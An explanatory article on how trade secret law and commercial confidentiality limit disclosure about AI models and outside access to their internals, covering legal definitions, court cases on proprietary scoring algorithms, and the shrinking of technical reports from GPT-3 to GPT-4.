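# Trade secrecy and commercial confidentiality as limits on AI disclosure and on access to model internals

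## What a trade secret is, and what can be withheld about an AI model

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) keep much of what they know about their models to themselves. An AI model is a program such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a computer adjusted step by step while processing a large body of text, images or other data. A developer such as OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, can withhold information about how it made a model, including what data and methods it used and how much computing power. It can also withhold the model itself, because customers can use a model over the internet without having a copy.

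Developers defend withholding information about their models on two commercial grounds that people often confuse. A trade secret is a legal category covering information that has economic value because others do not generally know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Commercial confidentiality is the wider practice of withholding business information, by contract or by choice, whether or not a court would consider it a trade secret. The difference matters to outsiders trying to find out why a model behaves as it does, because very few of the conditions and limits in trade secret law apply to a company's decision not to publish.

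### The legal test

*Sec. 1839* of the United States Code (2021) contains the federal definition of a trade secret, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 amended. Almost any financial, scientific or technical information can qualify, including methods, programs and compilations. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, an instruction that federal judges can read to juries, lists three requirements, which are that the information is actually secret, that the owner protected it reasonably, and that it has value because it is secret.

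The 2016 Act also changed the test for secrecy from whether "the public" knew the information to whether people who could make money from it did. State law had already moved in this direction. The *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985) is a model statute for states to enact, written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Its official commentary gives the example of a method of casting metal that is unknown to the general public but familiar throughout the foundry trade, and is therefore not a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a training technique that every large AI company already uses is not a trade secret, even if no outside researcher has heard of it. The commentary also extends protection to negative results, such as expensive research proving that a process does not work, so a developer's record of failed training runs could qualify.

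The European test is close to the American one. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires that information be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, traces the wording to Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property rights. Information can be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components" even where each component is public. The list of web pages in an AI training set, and their proportions, can therefore be a secret when anyone can open every page.

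Neither legal system gives the holder a monopoly on the knowledge. A rival may use it after discovering it independently, so two companies can hold the same trade secret at once. A rival may also buy a product and work out how it was made, which is called reverse engineering. The holder has a claim only against people who acquired, used or disclosed the secret wrongfully, and showing that a competitor hired someone who knew the secret is not enough. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against OpenAI because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

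A trade secret can also lose value without being disclosed. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, discusses a Texas case in which CreateAI, a former developer of self-driving trucks, accused a company founded by its former chief executive of taking its technology. The claimed secrets included methods for categorising and labelling road data. Brown argues that such know-how, built up over years for one generation of machine learning, may be worth much less to someone building with the next, even if it never leaked. This is a reason for outsiders to be a little sceptical when a company cites competition to justify withholding details of a model it retired some time ago.

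### Publication and disclosure in confidence

Publication ends a trade secret because the holder's property right depends on secrecy. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over data that the chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register pesticides. A holder loses the property interest if the secret is disclosed to others or the law forces the holder to let others use it. Monsanto could still have used the data to develop products or to win registration abroad, but the Court thought this irrelevant because the value of the right lay in exclusive access. An inventor who publishes an invention in a patent receives a temporary monopoly in exchange, while a company that publishes a trade secret gets no legal protection in return.

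A trade secret can remain a secret even if many people know it, provided each of them owes a duty of confidence. The commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act accepts controlled disclosure to employees and licensees as consistent with secrecy. Reasonable protection can consist of telling staff that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it and controlling who enters the plant. Courts do not expect extreme and costly defences against spies.

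In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a plaintiff without a lawyer alleged that OpenAI had misappropriated frameworks for AI development that she created while using ChatGPT. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls it the first decision to directly address whether putting a secret into such a service destroys it. SLW's *Can You Actually Keep It Secret?*, a law firm's account of what appears to be the same ruling, explains that she had disclosed the material to a party with no obligation to keep it secret, because the service's terms gave the provider rights over what users typed. The firm also warns against reading much into a thin decision by a district court.

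Governments can also receive secrets in confidence, as in *Monsanto*. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the pesticide statute promised companies that the EPA would not publish data that both the company and the agency considered trade secrets. The Supreme Court held that publishing data submitted in those years could amount to taking private property, for which the government would owe compensation. The statute made no such promise about data Monsanto submitted before or after that period, so the EPA could disclose that data without a taking. The Court added that it was for Congress to decide how much the public ought to see.

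Courts face the same problem when the secret is the subject of a lawsuit. The European Union's directive lets judges limit access to documents and hearings to a few people, who must include at least one person from each side and the parties' lawyers. Judges can then release a redacted judgment, with the secret passages removed. The directive also leaves in force any law that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, in the public interest, though such laws often have their own exceptions.

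### Confidentiality without a trade secret

Anyone may lawfully reverse engineer a product, which creates a problem for a company that sells access to a model. In *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), on the blog Written Description, Rutgers law professor Camilla Hrdy asks how a company can protect a technology as a secret while selling it to the public.

Developers keep the workings of their models secret partly by technical means and partly by contract. Toby Bond, an intellectual property lawyer, told Law360 that running a model in the cloud, rather than letting customers download it, makes it harder for competitors to discover how it works. Hrdy argues, in work summarised by Rutgers Law, that developers of closed models combine trade secret law with terms of use that limit reverse engineering and contain non-compete provisions. The EU trade secrets directive treats reverse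 engineering as lawful unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and allows other laws to restrict such agreements. These contractual limits have become more important as the technical barrier has weakened. When Hrdy asked a conference panel in 2023 whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, several panellists laughed. Hrdy later wrote for Rutgers Law that at least partial reverse engineering was clearly possible, which left its legality as the open question.

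Courts never test most decisions to withhold information about an AI model. When a developer leaves a figure out of a technical report, no judge asks whether rivals already knew it or whether it still has value. Trade secret law does not forbid a developer to publish its own secrets, so a company that declines to describe its training data "because it is a trade secret" is making a business decision and supporting it with its own legal opinion. That opinion may be right, but usually nobody checks it.

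### What a developer can keep back

For a single model the list is fairly long.

| Item | What it is | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and mixture | Where the training material came from, and in what proportions | Fact about how the developer made the model |
| Methods | The procedures for filtering data, training the model and correcting its behaviour | Fact about how the developer made the model |
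| Training compute | The total number of arithmetic operations used in training, written FLOP | Fact about how the developer made the model |
| Architecture | The arrangement and size of the model's parts | Fact about how the developer made the model, though anyone with the weights can largely work it out |
| Internal test results | What the developer's staff found when they tested the model | Fact about the model's development and behaviour |
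| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves | The artefact itself |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes an input | The artefact in operation |
| Reasoning traces | The text a model writes for itself before it answers | The artefact in operation |

Documentation-based transparency means written disclosure about how a developer built, tested and used a model. It includes technical reports, dataset summaries and model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model. Model internals are the weights, activations and gradients. Gradients measure how a small change in one part of the model would alter its output. Reasoning traces are ordinary text, not internals in this sense, but a developer can hide them from the user who asked the question.

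Researchers often need both a model's internals and documentation of how it was built, and neither can substitute for the other. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model has its complete internals but may still have no idea what data went into them. Even a perfect technical report contains no activations. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* describes an attempt to reproduce, on an open-weight model from Meta, a form of introspection that a researcher had reported in Claude, Anthropic's model family. The effect appeared in none of 400 trials. The Claude model may have been much larger, or Anthropic's later stages of training may have done something that Meta's did not. The post's author leaned weakly towards training as the explanation, but had to guess because Anthropic does not disclose the model's size.

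### Kinds of access

How much an outside examiner can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms in general use. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access allows the examiner to inspect or use the weights, activations and gradients, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see what changes. Outside-the-box access covers information about development and deployment, such as data, code, methods and internal test results.

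Suppose a model that answers questions about medicines tells a parent to give a child twice the safe dose of a syrup.

An examiner with black-box access can phrase the question in several hundred ways and may find that the error appears only when the question contains a certain brand name. That finding may be enough for a warning, but it does not show whether the fault lies in the model or in another component, such as a filter that edits the model's answers.

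With white-box access, the examiner can record the model's activations and may find that the brand name triggers the same internal pattern as syrups of half the strength. If the examiner overwrote that pattern and the model then gave the correct dose, that would be good evidence that the pattern caused the mistake. The examiner still would not know where the model learned the association.

Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data and test logs, could settle that. The training data might contain thousands of copies of an old leaflet, printed when the brand was sold at half strength. A test log might also show that the developer's staff had seen the error before release, which no study of the weights would reveal.

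The term "white-box access" is used in different ways, so readers of an audit that advertises it need to check what the access included. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the term for access to weights, training procedure and source code, though typically not the training data. Casper and colleagues would count the procedure and the code as outside-the-box. They also describe "de facto white-box access", in which the examiner can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. How much access an audit needs was already in dispute by 2021. Casper and colleagues report that Google lobbied the European Union that year, arguing that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code.

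### Four questions for any case

Cases of withholding that look alike often turn out to differ on one of four points:

1. What is the developer withholding?
2. From whom: the public, an auditor or a government?
3. On what ground: competition, security, public safety or legal exposure?
4. Could someone have examined the material without publishing it?

The first two are more or less matters of record. The third takes some care, because companies tend to give several grounds at once and only competition falls squarely within trade secret law. Security and public safety are easy to confuse. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects the outside world from harm by the system. Guarding weights against theft is a security measure. Omitting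 from a report the details of how a model could help someone make a weapon is a matter of public safety, and would be even if the developer had no competitors.

Legal exposure is the reason a company is least likely to volunteer for withholding information. A copyright owner can use a list of training sources as evidence. It is arguable whether the advantage of hiding such evidence is the kind of value that trade secret law protects. The preamble to the EU Trade Secrets Directive refers to a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential.

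The answer to the fourth question is a check on the other answers. A court can hear evidence in a closed room, an agency can accept data under a promise of confidentiality, and an auditor can sign an agreement and work on the developer's own machines. These arrangements carry some risk, because the holder of the secret can sue over a leak but can't undo it. But disclosure on those terms does not in itself end a trade secret. A developer that could have disclosed this way and still refused must have had some other reason, whether fear of a leak, the cost, or something it preferred the examiner not to find.

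## Proprietary algorithms in courts and in early explainability research, 2016 to 2019

Before chatbots, disputes over secret algorithms mostly concerned programs that scored people, such as defendants awaiting sentence or teachers who could lose their jobs. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, gave three reasons why people may be unable to tell how such a program reached its result. A company or government may be deliberately keeping the program secret. The people affected may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the program may be a product of machine learning, which can be too large and complex for even a skilled reader with all the code to understand.

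An auditor who promises confidentiality can examine a secret algorithm, and a hired expert can make up for a lack of technical skill, but neither helps much when the difficulty is the algorithm's complexity. Burrell's example was a small neural network, a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units, that recognises handwritten digits. The network did not divide the task into steps a person might use, such as looking for closed loops and horizontal bars, so a reader who looked at its weights learned little about how it worked.

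The courts at this time were dealing almost entirely with secrecy.

### The COMPAS score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed that he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to estimate how likely people with a similar history are to offend again. It rates the risk from one to ten on three scales, and it rated Loomis high risk on all of them. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for refusing probation. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

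Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions about his record, with the answers. He could not see how COMPAS weighed the answers or turned them into a score, because Northpointe considered this a trade secret. A defence expert testified that the sentencing court did not know this either, or even whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also contended that COMPAS counted a defendant's sex as a risk factor, while the state contended that it only compared men with men and women with women.

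Loomis argued that the secrecy violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court reasoned that he had been able to check the answers about his record, and that he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It also found that the judge had given the scores little or no weight and would have passed the same sentence without them. But it barred courts from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required written warnings in any report containing them. One warning is that the developer's claim of ownership has prevented disclosure of how the program weighs its factors, and another is that nobody had yet tested COMPAS against reoffending in Wisconsin.

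The argument that Loomis could check the answers is weak. He could have spotted a wrong number of arrests, but a correct number does not show that the program gave it a sensible weight. The judge's equal ignorance does not help a defendant much either, since a judge who cannot see the method cannot correct for its faults. The warnings have a similar problem, because a judge who is told to be careful still has no guidance on how far to discount the score.

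Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the program worked and received few answers. Northpointe, the one party that could have explained it, had asked to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused over her dissent. It is unclear what the company would have volunteered.

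### The Houston teachers

Ten months later, secrecy helped teachers who had challenged their algorithmic scores in court. The Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compares the growth in their pupils' test scores with the state average. SAS refused to show its code to the teachers or the district, and the district did not check the scores itself. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

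*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, concerned the narrow question of whether SAS had calculated a teacher's score correctly by its own method. Teachers could not check this. Even their expert, who had far greater access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores. Each score also depended on the others, so an error in one teacher's data could alter the results of every teacher in the district. The district had told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying to rerun the whole analysis.

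The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. An appeal court had held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute for a chance to test the samples. The judge reasoned that general information about EVAAS likewise did not let a teacher show that a particular score was wrong.

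The score mattered more in Houston than in *Loomis*, which partly explains why the courts ruled differently. Houston had set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by the EVAAS score. The judge did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore the score. The courts also differed on what a fair procedure requires. The Wisconsin justices were satisfied that Loomis could check the information used to calculate his score, while the Texas judge thought that a teacher must be able to check the score itself.

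The Houston ruling was preliminary. The judge allowed the claim about fair procedure to go to trial but rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching. The district settled later in 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement had in practice ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

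SAS kept its trade secrets, because the judge wrote that when a public agency bases such decisions on secret algorithms, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. Due process can therefore stop a government from using a secret program in a certain way, but on this reasoning it doesn't give outsiders access to the program. Due process also doesn't bind private companies that score their own customers or staff, since it applies only to governments.

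### Trade secrets in criminal trials

In a criminal trial, a defendant can ask the court to order disclosure of a proprietary algorithm. Its developer may then claim a privilege, a right to withhold evidence that the court would otherwise require. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Rebecca Wexler argues that no such privilege should exist for trade secrets in criminal cases.

Part of her argument is historical. According to Pamela Samuelson's review of the article on the law site Jotwell, courts at first recognised no trade secret privilege. It later gained acceptance in civil cases, where the person asking for a secret may be a business rival. California became the first state to extend it to criminal cases in 1991, and the aim there was to keep secrets from the public during a trial, not from the defendant. Criminal defendants are unlikely to use what they learn to compete with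 the secret's owner.

Wexler proposes using protective orders instead of a trade secret privilege. Under a protective order, a judge allows the defence to examine the material but forbids any other use of it. The developer keeps its trade secret because the defence receives the material in confidence. She argues that a privilege goes further than trade secret law requires and would encourage companies to claim secrecy too often.

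The California case of Martell Chubbs was the first in which an appeal court used trade secret privilege to block disclosure to a defendant. Prosecutors charged Chubbs with a 1977 murder, partly on the basis of results from TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program that calculates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect. The trial court ordered the company to hand over the source code, with protective measures. According to Midpage's summary of the 2015 decision, *People v. Chubbs*, the appeal court reversed the order because Chubbs had not shown specifically why he needed the code. That is difficult to show, because an expert can't easily identify a particular fault in code they have never read.

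The best defence of the privilege is probably that source code is rarely necessary. Cybergenetics had already disclosed TrueAllele's method, mathematical model, validation studies and manuals, and the appeal court thought this enough to judge whether the program was reliable. If the court was right, handing over the code would risk a leak for little benefit. Supporters also argue that companies will invest less in forensic software if they cannot protect it, and that trials will be less accurate as a result. Natalie Ram, in *Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018), replies that good tools for criminal justice do not depend on secrecy. Samuelson mentions prizes and government grants as other ways to pay for them.

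Validation studies are good evidence that a method works on the kinds of sample the researchers tried, but weaker evidence that the program handled one unusual sample correctly. An expert may well need the code to check that. A New Jersey court later accepted this argument, in a passage that Cybergenetics quotes to dispute it.

After Wexler posted a draft of her article in February 2017, Cybergenetics began offering defence experts limited access to its code under protective orders, as she reports in a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2018). This counts against the need for a trade secret privilege, since the company evidently found such access acceptable, at least on its own terms. Many courts still did not require it. Wexler found that state courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington had cited trade secrecy in refusing defence requests for forensic source code, according to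 the ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*.

### Proprietary or too complicated

A protective order is useful only if the expert can understand the material. Computer scientists were by then working on "explainable" machine learning, often by building a second, simpler model to imitate a complicated one and account for its predictions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) argued that people should not rely on such explanations when the stakes are high. She defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. These two conditions correspond to two of Burrell's three kinds of opacity.

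COMPAS was proprietary, but it is less clear whether it was also too complicated to understand. Rudin thought that its formula was probably nonlinear, so that the effect of one answer could depend on the others, and reported that it required more than 130 factors. Even so, an expert could have used a published formula to recalculate Loomis's scores, then changed one answer at a time to see what difference it made. The inputs were things people already understand, such as the number of earlier arrests. Disclosure would also have settled the argument about how the formula used a defendant's sex. Checking whether the scores were accurate in Wisconsin would still have required records of who went on to reoffend.

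Disclosing the formula would also have made mistakes easier to find. Rudin notes that people filling in the COMPAS survey often made typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A defendant can correct a wrong entry, but needs the formula to know whether the error affected the score.

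The dispute over race and COMPAS shows the limits of what outsiders could learn without the formula. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to wrongly receive a high score. Northpointe disputed the analysis. ProPublica needed only the scores and later arrests to compare error rates. But it also fitted its own model to the scores and inferred that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that a program that uses age and criminal history can produce scores that differ by race without using race. Nobody outside the company could check which explanation was right.

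In November 2019 OpenAI published all 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2, a large neural network that generates text, so anyone could run the model and inspect them. However, no single weight corresponded to a recognizable fact such as a number of arrests, and a researcher could trace every multiplication behind a sentence and still be unable to explain why the model wrote it. Publication did let outsiders begin to study the network's internals, which they could not do without the weights.

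Rudin's distinction between secrecy and complexity holds up, though the two obstacles are less independent than her definition suggests. She reports that a model with three simple rules, using only age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, but she saw no obvious way for a company to make money from it. Anyone who saw the three rules could copy them, so a company that charges for each prediction has some reason to prefer a model that customers cannot easily replace. Rudin recommends using models that people can understand from the start. This is persuasive for tables of data about defendants or borrowers, where she finds that simple models often do as well as complicated ones. She acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and she gives no example of a simple model that could replace one that writes text.

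### Datasheets and model cards

Other researchers tried to improve developers' documentation. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed an idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended use. They proposed that the people who assemble a dataset answer a list of questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the material, and what others should or should not use it for.

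Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, followed with *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented in 2019. A model card describes a model's intended uses, its performance and the data used to test it. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a high error rate for one group.

A model card for COMPAS could have answered some of the questions in *Loomis* without revealing Northpointe's formula. It might have stated which population the company used for comparison and the program's error rates for black and white defendants. It could not have shown Loomis how his own score was calculated.

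Both proposals were voluntary, and developers answered the questions themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recognised that a model card's reliability depends on the people who write it. They also allowed developers with proprietary training data to give only minimal information about it. A company could therefore follow the format while disclosing almost nothing about where its data came from.

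## How training data, methods and compute disappeared from technical reports, 2020 to 2023

The fullest public record of a large language model was usually its technical report, a long paper that the developer released when it announced the model, rather than its model card. In 2020, a technical report contained most of what an engineer would want to know before building a similar model. By the spring of 2023, OpenAI and Google were leaving nearly all of that out of the reports on their leading models.

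The parameter count and the token count, where the developer gives them, are especially useful for comparing these reports. The parameter count is the number of weights in the model. The token count is the amount of training text, measured in words or pieces of words.

### What the six reports contained

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described OpenAI's GPT-3 in enough detail for a reader to check the arithmetic. The model had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the training mix, a second collection of web pages 22%, two collections of books 8% each and English Wikipedia 3%. The report also explained how to work out the training compute. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, and the further step of working out how to adjust the weights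 triples the total. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues even reported a mistake in removing test questions from the training data. A bug had left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Readers could take the error into account when they looked at the scores.

However, the report described two book collections, Books1 and Books2, only as "internet-based", although together they supplied 16% of the training mix. OpenAI was also already withholding the model's weights, while still publishing most details of how it trained the model.

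*Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) announced a model with 540 billion parameters, which Google had trained on 6,144 specialised chips. The full paper came with a datasheet and a model card. It reported a training set of 780 billion tokens (quoted in *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting*, 2023), but described much of the data by category, such as books, news articles and social media conversations.

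In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta (2023) complained that most existing models relied on data that was either private or undocumented, and gave "Social media conversations" as an example. They listed seven data sources for their own model, with the share, size and filtering steps for each. Training the largest version took 2,048 graphics processors about 21 days. Meta released the weights to researchers.

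GPT-4 came out the following month. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no parameter count, token count or compute figure. It discloses that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the network design most language models use, and that OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data, then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI explained in one sentence that it was withholding the rest because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

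A chart in the same report shows that OpenAI could accurately predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but it doesn't show how much compute GPT-4 took. The prediction used the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L measures how badly a model predicts text, C is the compute used to train it, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. OpenAI did not give the constants, and it scaled the chart's horizontal axis so that GPT-4's own compute equals 1, so readers can't work out the actual amount.

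Google also withheld the size and training compute of PaLM 2 in its May 2023 report. It stated that the largest version was significantly smaller than PaLM but used more training compute. Google's public page *PaLM 2* mentions web pages, scientific papers and mathematical equations among the training data. Within a week of the announcement, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. Google declined to comment. By the GPT-3 formula, those figures imply about 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations, against 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM, which fits Google's statement that PaLM 2 used more compute.

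In July Meta went back to publishing most of the details, except for the data. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described the training text as a new mix of publicly available online data and named none of the sources.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Data sources | Compute | Method | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | Five datasets with shares, two of them barely described | Total, with the calculation | Detailed | No |
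| PaLM, April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | Mostly categories | Number of chips and their efficiency | Detailed | No |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 6.7 to 65.2 billion | 1 to 1.4 trillion | Seven sources with shares | Processors and days for the largest version | Detailed | To researchers |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | "Publicly available" and licensed data | Withheld | Bare outline | No |
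| PaLM 2, May 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | Categories | More than PaLM, no figure | Outline | No |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | 2 trillion | "Publicly available" data, unnamed | 3.3 million processor-hours | Detailed | Yes, except the 34-billion version |

Disclosure declined unevenly over these three years. The LLaMA report, which appeared less than a month before GPT-4, was more precise about data than the GPT-3 report. By then OpenAI and Google had begun competing for chatbot users, while Meta was giving its models away, which fits a commercial explanation. But GPT-4 was also the most capable of the six models by a wide margin, so the pattern fits a safety explanation too.

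### OpenAI's two grounds

OpenAI's report gave competition and safety as reasons for its secrecy, as if they carried equal weight. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, put competition first in interviews that week. He told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that the secrecy was mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He described safety mostly as a future concern, saying that more capable models could do serious harm and that it would then be important to limit what others knew about how to make them.

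Sutskever gave a similar account to Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change. OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others. When Vincent asked why the company had changed its approach, Sutskever replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He thought it made no sense to give AI away if it was going to become extremely powerful.

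The technical report alone would not have shown how OpenAI ranked competition and safety as reasons for secrecy, because a company could omit the same details out of concern about rivals or terrorists. Sometimes the choice of details suggests the motive. It is hard to see how someone could do harm with GPT-4's parameter count or its carbon footprint, which Kahn also lists among the things OpenAI withheld, but both could help a rival estimate what the model cost to train and run. It would seem a stretch for OpenAI to reply that the parameter count could also help a hostile government estimate how much it would need to spend, since anyone could use GPT-4 by buying a subscription.

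OpenAI gave one general justification for withholding the architecture, hardware, compute, data and training method. Meta, by contrast, gave a specific reason for withholding the weights of the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, saying it had not had time to test them sufficiently for harmful behaviour. An outsider can at least judge whether that reason fits what was withheld.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could disclose the details without publishing them. It planned to give further technical information to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific value, but in the passage it did not name them or set a date. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons were good but that individual companies should not be making such decisions alone. She wanted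 independent third parties to have a larger role.

### The case for withholding

The commercial argument for secrecy is stronger than critics of GPT-4's report tended to admit. A large training run costs so much that the developer cannot try many versions. OpenAI explained in the GPT-4 report that it put so much work into predicting results from small models because extensive tuning of a model that size is not feasible. A rival who knew which settings worked would skip most of those experiments. It would still have to pay for its own training run, but it would get the research behind the method for free.

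Meta's LLaMA models, for example, built on research that other developers had published. In the LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues credited GPT-3 for one change to their network's design, PaLM for another and the open model GPT-Neo for a third. They also relied on research by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind into how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. Their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of its size. Meta was entitled to use this research, but a company selling access to a model might understandably decide to publish less after reading the paper.

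Publication also cannot be undone, whereas a developer that withholds a method can still release it later. Meta intended LLaMA's weights for researchers, but they leaked online within weeks. If nobody yet knows whether a technique is dangerous, there is some sense in withholding it. Disclosing a trade secret is also irreversible, so the same argument supports withholding a method for commercial reasons.

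If publication speeds up everyone's work, it also speeds up the work of careless developers. The commercial and safety grounds for secrecy overlap here. Someone who believes that AI is advancing too fast to control has a reason to welcome secrecy between companies, whatever the companies' motives.

The case for withholding these details has weaknesses, though none is decisive. The argument that publication is irreversible applies to every technical report, including the one on GPT-3, so a company cannot use it alone to decide when to publish. Publishing after a fixed delay would preserve most of the benefit of secrecy. The companies also depend on the openness they are giving up. GPT-4 is a Transformer, and OpenAI could build it partly because Google's researchers had published the design.

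Secrecy may not hold competitors back for long. In July 2023, the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training details were secret. Llama 2 was still well behind GPT-3.5 at writing code, and further behind GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU.

### What outsiders lost

Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know about a model's training data to judge where the model will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car, which he would not trust in snow if it had not been trained on snowy conditions.

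Withholding training data also makes test scores harder to verify. If exam questions appear in the training data, a model may be remembering answers instead of working them out. OpenAI checked for this and reported that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the problems in its exams. It ran each exam again without those problems and reported the lower of the two scores. It also found that parts of one test collection had accidentally been included in the training data, and dropped that collection from its results. Outsiders could not repeat these checks without the data. With GPT-3, they could at least see which datasets most of the text came from.

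### Copyright

Legal exposure is a third possible motive, which OpenAI's report does not mention. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, and a lot of it is copyrighted. Vincent asked Sutskever whether this was one reason for the secrecy. "Training data is technology," Sutskever answered, adding that OpenAI withheld the data for much the same reason as the parameter count. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data included no pirated material.

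His silence doesn't show what was in the data, since few executives would answer that question without a lawyer. His comparison of the data with the parameter count is less convincing. A rival might want to know both, but authors could sue only over the data.

Meta's experience shows that naming training data carried a legal risk. The LLaMA paper listed Books3, a large collection of books copied from a pirate website, among its sources. In July 2023 three authors sued Meta over LLaMA, and their complaint pointed to that entry. The Llama 2 report, which did not name its sources, came out later that month. Meta had probably decided what the report would contain before the suit, so the timing does not show that the suit caused the omission, but a company could see the legal risk without being sued.

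The phrase "publicly available" does not help a copyright owner much. Books3 was publicly available too, in the sense that anyone could download it.

### Hiding a design as a form of protection

The argument over whether hiding a system's design protects it is older than computers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) cites Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as the maxim "The enemy knows the system being used."

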